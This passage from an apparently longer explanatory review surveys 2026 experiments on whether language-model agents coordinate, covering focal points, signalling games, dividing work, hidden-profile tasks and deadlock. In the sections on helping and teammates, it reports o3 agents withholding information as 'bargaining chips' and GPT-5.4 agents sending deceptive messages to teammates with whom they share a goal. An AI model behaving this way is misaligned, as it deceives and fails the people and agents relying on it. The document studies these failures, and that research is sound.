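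The same information can matter a great deal in a game where it favours one action. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. The models often used the contested argument from Hi-Lo that a partner will choose as they do. If so, the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint betrayal, and joint cooperation has the higher payoff.

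The effect wasn't universal. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed its partner at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80% but never at 100%. In the stag hunt, Kundu and colleagues found that the score mattered mainly when it was low.

Telling players that their partner is a copy should also help when they need to choose differently, because they can then anticipate that their partner may have the same idea. In Ballestero and colleagues' divergence treatment, models told they faced a copy wrote more about choosing at random. Agreement fell by only about two points on average, but it fell substantially among models not designed to reason at length before answering.

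The experiment has two limits as evidence about disclosure. First, the researchers compared each model with copies that had received the same information. If a model switched from Paris to New York on learning that its partner was a person, its copies would probably switch too. Their agreement with each other might not change, even though the model had become better at matching Americans. Comparing its answers with people's would better test whether it had used the information well.

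Second, the experiment varied what kind of partner a model had, but not whether the partner shared its goal. The instructions told the model that it would receive a reward if both players gave the same answer, but didn't say that the partner would gain too, or even that the partner was trying to match. The instructions were clearer for the human participants, who were told that their partner was completing the same session, and in Aharon and colleagues' study, where both players were told to expect points. Neither study tested goal disclosure directly by stating the partner's goal in some prompts and not in others.

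### Similar habits or reasoning about a partner?

If two copies of a model both answer "Toyota" out of habit, they match without using a focal point. Salience is shared in the fuller sense only if each model's choice depends on what it expects its partner to choose.

Language models that choose the same option because of similar training could still be using a focal point. People's focal points also come from a common background, which, on Lewis's account, they use as evidence of what others will expect. Models may use their similar training in the same way, or they may just produce the answer that it makes most likely.

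The picking treatment provides some evidence that the models do more than repeat their habits. When they could name any positive number, only 6% of their answers were 1, and they chose 7 and 42 more often. When they gained by matching, 79% of their answers were 1. Likewise, E rose from 8% of their letters to 50%. A general drop in randomness, such as from lowering the temperature, would have made the existing favourites more common rather than replacing them. Agreement also rose about as much between different models as between copies of one model, so the change was not peculiar to a single model.

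But a model could change its answer without reasoning about its partner. Descriptions of Schelling's puzzles are common in books and articles, so a model may have learned that 1 is the usual answer to this kind of question and give it whenever a prompt looks like a coordination puzzle. This habit would be useful, but the model wouldn't adjust its answer for an unusual partner.

We also can't attribute the 58% agreement under free choice to habit and the extra 14 points to reasoning. The models named Toyota 92% of the time when choosing freely and 98% when trying to match. When trying to match, a model might have stayed with Toyota out of habit, or because it correctly expected its partner to name Toyota. The picking treatment can show that a reward changed what models did, but not why they stayed with an answer they would have given anyway.

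The models' written reasoning seems to offer a way around this problem. Ballestero and colleagues used another language model to sort it into categories. When models chose freely, most of their reasoning mentioned no strategy or just named an obvious answer. When they gained by matching, in most of it they considered what the partner would think of or looked for a natural focal point. In a transcript from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was more explicit. It had to pair two signals with two levers the same way its partner would, and it proposed alphabetical order as a "Schelling point".

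These texts show that models can describe the right strategy, which their answers alone could not show, but they are weaker evidence that the strategy produced the answers. When models gained by matching, the share of reasoning in the strategic categories rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement rose by only 14 points. Some models only summarized their reasoning, and GPT-4o supplied almost none. The categories are also hard to tell apart, because "everyone thinks of Paris first" and "Paris is the natural choice" may express the same thought.

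Ballestero and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly right, because models start out very similar and also adjust how similar they are when they benefit from it. Aharon and colleagues are more cautious about the models' reasoning, which they think is often arbitrary tie-breaking. The models' mistakes in the tailor and surgeon game support this caution.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about teams of unlike agents. If models match mainly because they have similar habits, they should do much worse when a partner has different ones, and telling them about the difference shouldn't help much. If they reason well about their partner, they should move towards the answers that partner is likely to give. The fall from 72% to 52% when the partner was a different model shows that similarity matters. But the models in those pairs had no information about which model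 they were facing, so they couldn't adjust to it.

All the agents in the campaign simulation ran on Llama 3.3 70B, so none had a partner running on a different model. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, two copies of that model gave the same answer 68% of the time when they had no reason to match and 81% when rewarded for matching. The campaign agents had different profiles and saw different posts, so they would probably have agreed less often than those copies did.

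## Why do language models with a shared goal still fail to coordinate?

Agents that share a goal can fail as a team for different reasons. They may face several equally good options and choose different ones, like the two agents at the ten meeting places. They may not recognise that no convention exists, and act on a rule their partner doesn't follow. Or they may know what would serve the goal and not do it. Experiments from 2026 found all three failures, and a remedy for one can fail to fix the others or make them worse.

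### A light that could mean cat or dog

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Adrian Hayler and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested language models in small games in which both players always get the same reward. They told each agent in the prompt that the reward was joint and that its partner would be independently developed, and instructed it to choose whatever would work best with such a partner. Researchers call this cross-play, as opposed to self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself. This kind of test comes from a 2020 paper by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues on "other-play", a way of training game-playing programs not to rely on arbitrary labels.

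In the game that Hayler and colleagues studied most closely, Cat and Dog, Alice can see an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. A wall separates them, but Alice controls a light on Bob's side. She moves first:

| Alice's move | What Bob learns | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| End the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Remove the wall | Which animal it is | 5 (a cost of 5, then 10 for a correct guess) |
| Turn the light on, or leave it off | Only whether the light is on | 10 if Bob guesses correctly, −10 if he guesses wrongly, 0.5 if he declines to guess |

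If the two had agreed that a lit bulb means "cat" and an unlit one means "dog", they would earn 10 every time. The opposite agreement would work just as well. But they haven't agreed on anything. If Alice thinks Bob will read her signal correctly with probability p, she expects 10p − 10(1 − p) from signalling, and this is better than revealing the animal only if

20p − 10 > 5, or p > 0.75

Nothing in the game favours either meaning, so Alice has little reason to put p above one-half. At one-half, a signal is worth nothing on average, so she should remove the wall. Bob also has a safe option, so if he sees only the light, he should guess only when he is more than 52.5% sure what it means.

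With the ten meeting places, an agent that realises there is no convention still has to guess where to go. In Cat and Dog, the same realisation is worth 5 points, so the game is a good test of whether a model recognises when there is no convention.

Many models didn't act as if they had. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with a copy of itself, averaged −0.75 over 100 games, and 53% of those games ended with a reward of zero or less. GPT-5.2 did much better, averaging 4.5, with 9% of games ending at zero or less. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall.

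### Two "natural" conventions

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that this made signalling risky. It still reasoned that turning the light on should mean "cat", because an action would usually go with the first animal named. It reconsidered removing the wall for a safe 5 points, but thought a possible 10 was much better. GPT-5.2 saw the light and wrote that "the natural convention" was for it to mean "dog", as a kind of warning. It didn't consider declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

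Either argument would be a reasonable way to look for a focal point, but the two lead to opposite conclusions. Neither model took into account how likely its partner was to use the same argument.

Hayler and colleagues think such failures happen partly because models don't recognise that there is no shared convention, and partly because they reason poorly about how a partner will interpret a signal, but say their experiments can't separate the two causes. The published reasoning suggests that a dislike of losing 5 points also matters, because Gemini recognised that the choice was arbitrary and signalled anyway.

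Sometimes a model follows a convention that its partner isn't using. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand to get it to play a newly drawn 1. Another of the 1s was a useless duplicate. Many human players follow a rule that partners should hint only at cards worth playing. GPT-5.2 interpreted the hint by that rule and played the duplicate, which ended the game with a score of zero.

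Models also wrote programs that specified in advance how both Alice and Bob would play. Almost all worked well by themselves, averaging 9.75 out of 10 in Cat and Dog. When a program by one model played with a program by another, the average fell to −0.5. Even programs from the same model didn't always agree. Pairs of programs written separately by Gemini 3 Pro always scored 10, while such pairs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. There were only a few pairs for each model.

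Many of the programs paired the options in order, with "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which reverses the meaning of the light. Alphabetical order can also fail, because agents may read the instructions in different languages. In German, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

In another game, two obvious clues favored different levers, and either clue would have worked if everyone had used it. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, 1.01 instead of 1, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Like the San Diego students with their three cards, the models failed to settle on one of several options.

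Models did well when the meaning of the options pointed to one answer. In a hinting game, one player has to indicate a card in the other's hand by showing a card from its own. In nearly every game, four models gave the hint a person would give, even when this meant showing a card that had nothing in common with the target to rule out the alternative. With the hardest type of hand, they still won 92% of the time.

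### What happened when the partner was a copy?

If a model consistently treats one convention as natural, a copy should treat the same one as natural, and the two could signal safely. To test this, Hayler and colleagues added a statement to the Cat and Dog prompt that the partner was an identical instance of the same model, then prompted each model 100 times from the same point in the game.

Once it had the new information, GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It could have gained from this by turning the light on for only one of the two animals, but it turned the light on for both. A light that is always on gives Bob an even chance of guessing correctly, which is worth 0 on average, whereas removing the wall would have been worth 5. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less careful. As Alice, they removed the wall about 50% of the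 time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they guessed more often instead of taking the safe half-point.

The models behaved as if a shared convention existed, although they didn't have a consistent one of their own. Perhaps GPT-5.2, seeing only one animal at a time, treated the light as a way to announce that animal and didn't work out what it would have done if it had seen the other. Accurate information about the partner worsened the team's prospects. In the naming tasks that Ballestero and colleagues used, the same information barely changed how often models matched, but those models had no safe option to abandon.

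Here the agents failed to recognise that no convention existed, which shows a risk in telling agents about their teammates. The information can make an agent more confident that its partner will understand it without helping the partner do so. However, the agents in this experiment knew from the start that they shared a goal, and the new information was that their partner was the same model.

### Are newer models better at this?

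The results for newer models are mixed. An appendix to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports how often three of them removed the wall at different settings for how much they reason before acting:

| Model playing Alice | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made a large difference for Claude Opus 5 but very little for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The average score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, fell from 3.2 at the low reasoning setting to 0.9 at the high one, because when it reasoned longer, it more often made up a convention that it expected its partner to share. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all twenty of its games as Alice, with four different partners.

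The best models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and more capable in general, but the reversal from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason not to assume that they have therefore solved the problem.

The wording of the game also affected some models, although the payoffs stayed the same. When a red and a blue light replaced "on" and "off", GPT models removed the wall more often and the two careful small models removed it less often.

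### Giving every agent the same principles

Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents a short set of written principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Their first version told agents to avoid any division of roles that could be reversed and any signal whose meaning could be swapped for another that would work equally well. Different developers would still have to agree on the text, but they could do so once, without knowing which situations their agents would face.

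The researchers tested this in Cat and Dog, pairing Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with one another and with themselves. Each of the 16 pairings played five games. The average score was 3.3 without the principles, but with them every pairing scored a perfect 5 in every game. Showing the agents examples of good coordination from other games raised the average only to 4.3, and some pairings still lost points. With so few games, the benefit of the examples is uncertain, but they clearly worked less well than the principles.

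The principles lowered scores in games where agents could build a convention as they played. In one game, agents played ten rounds of a version of Cat and Dog with coloured levers in place of the animals. An agent could signal in the first round, let its partner see what the signal had meant, and keep using it from then on. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With them, both averaged 50 because they paid to reveal the answer in every round.

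Something similar happened in a game with a fragile bridge, which collapses if both players stay on it too long. One player has to go first, and it doesn't matter which. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast's agents stopped making the bridge collapse, but they more often waited for each other, and the share of games that failed rose from 14% to 30%. Under the principles, agents should distrust an arbitrary choice of leader, but in this game the team needs to make one to settle who goes first.

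So the principles address agents' failure to recognise that no convention exists, but they don't help agents choose one and can discourage them from doing so. An automated search for a better text produced a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". For Grok 4.1 Fast, this sentence worked better than the original principles across the games as a whole.

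### Copies that collide and copies that scatter

The fragile bridge needs two agents to do different things, which is hard for copies of the same model. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied teams that must sometimes split up and sometimes meet. To succeed, two agents had to take all eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, within ten steps. They chose at the same time and couldn't exchange messages. In some episodes, an agent could take a target only if its partner chose a different one. In others, both had to choose the same target in the same step. Mixed episodes contained targets of both kinds.

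Yuan and colleagues first tried the simplest ways of making two copies differ. They called one agent Leader and the other Follower. At temperature zero, with almost no randomness, the agents never divided all the targets, with or without these labels. Because the labels didn't assign targets, both agents went for the most obvious one and collided, then revised their choices in the same way and collided again. A higher temperature sometimes separated them by chance, but also did so when they needed to meet.

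There is a limit to what chance can do here. Two agents with the same probabilities of choosing each of eight targets will pick the same one at least one time in eight. If each picks evenly among the targets that are left, the chance that they finish in four steps without a collision is

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

Agents choosing at random would successfully divide the targets about 98% of the time, because they have ten steps, with six to spare. Ordinary agents running on Qwen3.5-35B, the study's main model, succeeded in only 41% of these episodes because they kept favouring the same targets, even at a moderate temperature. Random choice would have been useless in the episodes where the agents had to meet.

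The researchers compared several kinds of instructions, using 150 episodes of each type:

| What the instructions asked agents to do | Divide the targets | Meet at each target | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Choose the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
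| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Work out a division of labour for the team | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The instructions in the second row came from Aharon and colleagues, and those in the third were the written principles of Hayler and colleagues. Neither set helped much in a task where agents had to tell when to separate and when to meet.

Predicting the partner's choice helped agents divide the targets, but it can fail when the partner is a copy. If A expects B to take the red ball and so goes for the blue one, B may reason the same way and also go for the blue one. Agents predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to separate. Seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't make these predictions more accurate. Prediction could also keep agents from meeting,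 because when several targets were equally salient, each agent broke the tie in its own way and they went to different targets.

The last row is Yuan and colleagues' own method, which gives the paper its name. The instructions tell each agent to work out whether a target needs one agent or both, and whether its own label already gives it a share of the work. The agent then derives a plan for the whole team and does its own part, which is close to team reasoning. For example, both agents might put the targets in alphabetical order. They would then both take the first target if they have to meet, but if they have to separate, the Leader would take the first and the Follower the second.

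To coordinate, the agents needed both a rule for dividing the work and some difference between them that the rule could use. When they had identical descriptions and the temperature was zero, they divided the targets successfully in only 0.7% of episodes. With the same instructions, they succeeded every time when labeled Leader and Follower, and 92.7% of the time with the bare labels A0 and A1. Raising the temperature to 1 without labels increased the success rate to only 11.3%.

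Another test suggests that ordinary agents had been so good at meeting because they mostly chose whichever target came first in their list. When the researchers showed the two agents the same targets in different orders, success in these episodes fell from 96.7% to 0.7%. With the team-planning instructions, success fell only to 92%, because agents often sorted the names themselves and so reached the same order.

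The campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation also saw different lists of posts, since half of each agent's feed came from randomly chosen accounts. That may be one reason they re-shared the same posts much less consistently than they re-shared their teammates' posts in general.

The agents in these episodes knew which targets they had to take and could tell whether to meet or separate, but they failed to coordinate because the ordinary instructions gave them no common way to decide who went where. Separating can be easier when the partner runs on a different model. The average for agents that predicted their partner rose from 71.1% to 83.8% when the partner ran on Gemma-4-26B.

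Yuan and colleagues designed both the test and the method that did best on it, which may have favoured the method. But the method also beat prediction in two existing tests. In one, five agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. Agents using the method kept the resource going for 85% of the game on average, compared with 32% for agents that predicted one another. All the models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and stronger models might need less guidance.

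### When helping costs nothing

In the failures described so far, the agents didn't know which action would work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which they did know. Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, usually held by other agents. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request and send as much information as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they sent.

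Every agent received a prompt stating that its goal was "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and that it should cooperate with the others. An agent earned revenue by submitting a completed task. Sending information did not affect the sender's own revenue, so even a selfish agent had no reason to refuse. The best policy was for each agent to ask for the information it needed, send whatever others asked for and submit finished tasks at once. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks.

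The eight models differed widely in how much they helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents completed 79% as many tasks as the program, o3-mini's 50% and o3's only 17%, although o3 is more capable than o3-mini. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, and agents had to decide whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request, and agents only had to ask and submit.

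| Model | Agents did everything | System sent the requests | System answered the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Agents running on o3 could do the work, since they reached 95% of the program's output when they didn't depend on each other's help. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. They supplied information readily but were bad at asking for it and at submitting tasks.

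The private notes that agents wrote before acting support the view that o3 was holding back. A keyword search found language about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The task did not call for bargaining, but the prompt showed agents a board with everyone's revenue, which may have suggested a competition.

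The test separates unwillingness from inability less cleanly than Yadav and colleagues suggest. Agents running on o3-mini answered 95% of requests when they did everything themselves, yet they performed far worse when the system sent the requests. They also failed to submit many tasks for which they had all the information. The automatic requests may have distracted them. The evidence of deliberate withholding is much stronger for o3, which answered only about 60% of requests in either version and wrote openly about leverage.

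Two small changes helped a good deal. Spelling out the best policy in three steps doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Paying the sender a bonus of a tenth of a task's earnings for each piece of information nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, though that was still only about half of what the program achieved. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already doing well.

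These agents failed to act on their goal even though they knew what it was, who shared it, who held the information they needed and what a helpful teammate would do. A focal point couldn't have helped, because they had only one sensible option. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may help more often. But the results show that putting a shared goal in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it, even when the prompt also tells it to cooperate. The campaign agents, which were given a similar instruction, did support one another, perhaps partly because each re-share also promoted the agent's own hashtag.

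### Teammates that misled each other

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5.4 deceived each other even when they shared a goal and should have had no reason to. The agents gathered resources for a settlement and could talk freely. Their goals were written as a story, and the prompts didn't mention deception or strategy.

When all the agents had fully aligned goals, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for groups with a mixture of goals. Competing agents tended to stop talking and hoard what they found, which left fewer messages in which to mislead anyone, so their lower rate doesn't mean they were more trustworthy.

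Most of the deception among aligned agents seems to have been unplanned. They deceived on impulse in more than four rounds for every one in which they had planned to. Among competing agents, the ratio was almost exactly reversed. Invented claims became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's supplies ran down. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the same simulation, concludes that deception depended more on scarcity than on whether the agents' goals were aligned.

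This is another failure to act on the goal, but it looks different from o3's bargaining. An unplanned false claim may be closer to careless reporting than to a lie, but it misleads a teammate who relies on it just as much. Such claims also make it harder to improve coordination by letting agents talk, since teammates can use a message to settle on an action only if they can trust it.

In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents planned to deceive, they withheld information but sent no deceptive messages, so counting false messages would miss much of the planned deception.

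## What do discussion and observation add among language models?

Discussion can help a team choose among equally good plans, as when one agent proposes place 4 and the other accepts. It can also let agents share facts that only some of them know, and divide the work so that two agents don't both take one task and leave another undone. Whether a one-time disclosure can replace discussion depends on which of these the team needs.

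If the agents only have to choose the same plan, a designer can give them any rule that picks one out. To divide the work, they also need a difference between them that the rule can use, such as Yuan and colleagues' Leader and Follower labels. Discussion is harder to replace when agents hold private facts, because the designer presumably didn't know those facts in advance, or could have given them to everyone. A list of teammates isn't enough to pick a plan, divide the work or share private facts, but it does show an agent whom to ask.

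### Settling conflicts without negotiating

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek tested how well agents could settle conflicts after a single exchange of information. Two to six simulated robots had to reach an equal number of goals on a grid with obstacles, and the team finished when its last robot arrived. Each robot had its own copy of a language model, with access to the whole map and every robot's distance to every goal. The copies ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once.

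When two robots wanted the same goal, each copy independently named the robot that should have it. If both copies named the same robot, that robot took the goal and the other went to its next choice. If the copies disagreed, they lost a step and tried once more. If they disagreed again, a random draw decided.

Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team needs 8 steps if robot 1 takes G but only 5 if robot 2 does, so both copies should name robot 2.

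Seven models produced 8,511 conflicts on 100 maps. For five of the models, copies of the same model agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and for the best, Gemma 4 12B, they agreed 99% of the time. The rates for the two Llama models were 71% and 61%. Most conflicts involved only two robots, and two copies naming one of them at random would agree half the time, so the weakest model did only a little better than chance.

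Agreement alone is easy to get. In the study's control runs, the robot with the lowest number always got the contested goal. This lowest-index rule guarantees agreement without any messages or reasoning, but it ignores distances. In the example, it would give G to robot 1, and the team would need three extra steps. The control runs started from the same maps and rankings as the models' runs, so comparing the two shows what the models' choices added. All seven models finished faster on average than the rule, by between 0.28 and 2.76 steps. The number of runs that failed to finish within 100 steps fell from 37 under the rule to 9 with the models. Teams running on the two Gemma models took about 0.6 steps longer on average than the best possible assignment.

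In the robots' conflicts, one outcome was usually better than the other, unlike in the example of the ten meeting places. The researchers included the payoffs in the prompt, so the copies could succeed by both looking for the best outcome, as in Hi-Lo. Sinishaw and colleagues don't report separate results for conflicts with equally good outcomes, which would be the harder test.

Using identical models also made agreement easier. The copies ran at temperature zero, and their prompts listed the robots in the same order and differed only in a line saying which robot each copy spoke for. The copies could therefore have agreed just by habitually naming the first robot on the list. But the best models agreed on good outcomes too. On a scale from −1 (the worst possible outcome of a conflict) to 1 (the best), Gemma 4 12B averaged 0.98, while the weaker Llama model averaged 0.29.

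The study didn't test teams that mixed different models, and it doesn't measure what negotiation would have added, because no team could negotiate. But with 99% agreement on mostly good choices, the teams had little left to negotiate. Each robot also knew which goals the others preferred, not just that they shared a goal.

### Pooling what each agent knows

Language models do much worse when each agent has a fact that the others need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists have used since the 1980s to study group decisions. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold.

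In one task, four agents choose one of three places to shelter. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, still reachable by a driveway.

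Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups reached the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with about 98% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents weren't told that they had different information, and many agreed on the obvious answer before anyone had mentioned the decisive facts.

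Li and colleagues then tried to find out where the discussions went wrong, using groups of four GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks:

| What the researchers changed | Right answers after discussion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.3% |
| Told agents that their information might differ | 36.7% |
| Told agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Made one agent argue against the others | 49.2% |
| Made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

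The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they didn't reliably mention them, even when told to. Extending the discussion from 15 to 20 rounds reduced the success rate to 13.3%.

A one-time disclosure can therefore pool information very well, but only if the agents that hold the facts disclose them. The agents in these groups already knew who they were working with, and that didn't lead them to share what mattered. Disclosing everything was also easy here because each agent had only a handful of facts. An agent that had read a thousand pages would have to choose what to pass on, and might need questions from its teammates to choose well.

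Discussion may still have helped after agents had shared all the facts. Groups that disclosed everything did better than single GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts, which scored 73.3% on the same three tasks, though three tasks are too few to be sure. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks in the full set, and the researchers kept only those that it could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them. This selection guaranteed a large gap between GPT-4.1's scores with and without all the facts, but it doesn't explain why discussion closed so little of that gap.

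People also did poorly. Discussion raised their success rate on the three tasks from 12.5% to 38.5%, still well below the 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

Discussion looks more useful in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), in which Wang, Yang and colleagues gave teams of agents a shared reward and split the relevant information among them. For example, two agents might plan a menu, each knowing about different ingredients and preferences. In another set of tasks, three agents assigned jobs to team members with different skills and resources, and one of the three made the final decision. Teams could talk for up to six rounds.

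The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that had all the information and decided in one round. For the job assignments, they also tested teams in which every agent had all the information. The table gives these teams' average rewards as a percentage of the best possible, without calculation tools:

| Model | Team with split information | One agent with all information | Team with all information |
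|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Splitting the information among agents reduced every team's reward. But teams did better than a single agent when both had all the information, and with GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1 mini, even teams with split information scored slightly higher than the single agent. Wang and colleagues think this is because discussion lets agents notice and correct mistakes. The single agent had only one round, so some of the benefit may have come from taking a second look, which an agent could also do alone.

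The type of information mattered too. When the guests' food preferences came as numbers, GPT-5.1 teams scored 95.6, almost as high as the 96.7 for a single agent with all the information. When some of the preferences came as partial descriptions in words, the teams scored only 56.0, compared with 90.7 for the single agent. Teams of weaker models struggled even with numbers. On the numerical menus, a single GPT-4.1 mini agent scored 94.6, while a team scored 12.1.

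### Working with a partner

Some of the difficulty lies in communication itself. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had 32 models solve small mazes alone and with a copy of themselves. A model working alone received two maps, each with about half the squares hidden, which together showed the whole maze. In a pair, each agent received one of the maps, and both had to agree on every move. The pair therefore had the same information as the single agent but had to exchange it.

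In a maze experiment, almost every model did worse in a pair than alone. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.39 for GPT-4.1 mini, although GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone. All pairs could talk, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done without talking.

One transcript shows that talking requires a convention of its own. Two Grok 3 agents described squares with pairs of numbers, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Either order would have worked if both had used it. The agents didn't notice the mismatch straight away because the start and the goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which look the same in either order.

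Agents running on o3 often avoided this by stating a coordinate system in their first message and listing every square they could see. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 also considerably improved a conversation that two copies of GPT-4.1 mini then continued without o3. The message was in effect a one-time disclosure of how to talk about the maze, and it made the rest of the discussion more useful.

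### Dividing the work

In the maze, both agents want to make the same move. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a problem in which agents get stuck if they all do the same thing. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced it in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock.

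With no messages and an ordinary description of the task, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs and GPT-5.2 agents in 25%. A program that chose actions at random deadlocked in 13%. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, copies of one model tend to make the same move at the same time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied what the Gemini agents could do or knew:

| Condition | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per step |
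|---|---|---|
| No messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| No messages, but an instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| No messages, but a rule about which fork to pick up first | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages hardly helped, because the agents all announced their plans at the same moment. If several had the same plan, they learned this only when it was time to act. With three rounds, they could see the clash and change their plans.

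The rule worked at least as well as discussion. Even-numbered philosophers reached for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, so they couldn't all end up waiting for one another. The agents with the rule also ate more often, and discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model. A one-time disclosure can therefore be better than discussion for dividing the work if it contains a suitable rule and the agents have different numbers or labels.

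Each condition had only 20 or 30 runs. No deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also tested messages with only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst without them.

### Is "as good as deliberation" a high standard?

The benefit of discussion depends on the task and the kind of discussion. On the three hidden-profile tasks, GPT-4.1 agents succeeded 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, while single agents with all the facts succeeded 73.3% of the time. Discussion closed about 31% of that gap, so another method could match it on these tasks and still fail most of the time. In the fork game, however, three rounds of messages removed nearly all the deadlocks, so matching that result would be impressive.

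The planning sessions in Orlando and colleagues' simulation were more like the single round of messages, because the campaign agents couldn't reply to one another's recommendations before acting. Nearly matching those sessions on several measures was therefore a fairly modest achievement.

But the campaign agents had less need to pool information than the groups in the hidden-profile tasks. They all knew the candidate and the hashtag, and their feeds already showed much of what they might have told each other. So the failures in those tasks don't show that the campaign agents discussed things badly. The stag hunt experiments showed that the value of messages depends on the game among people too.

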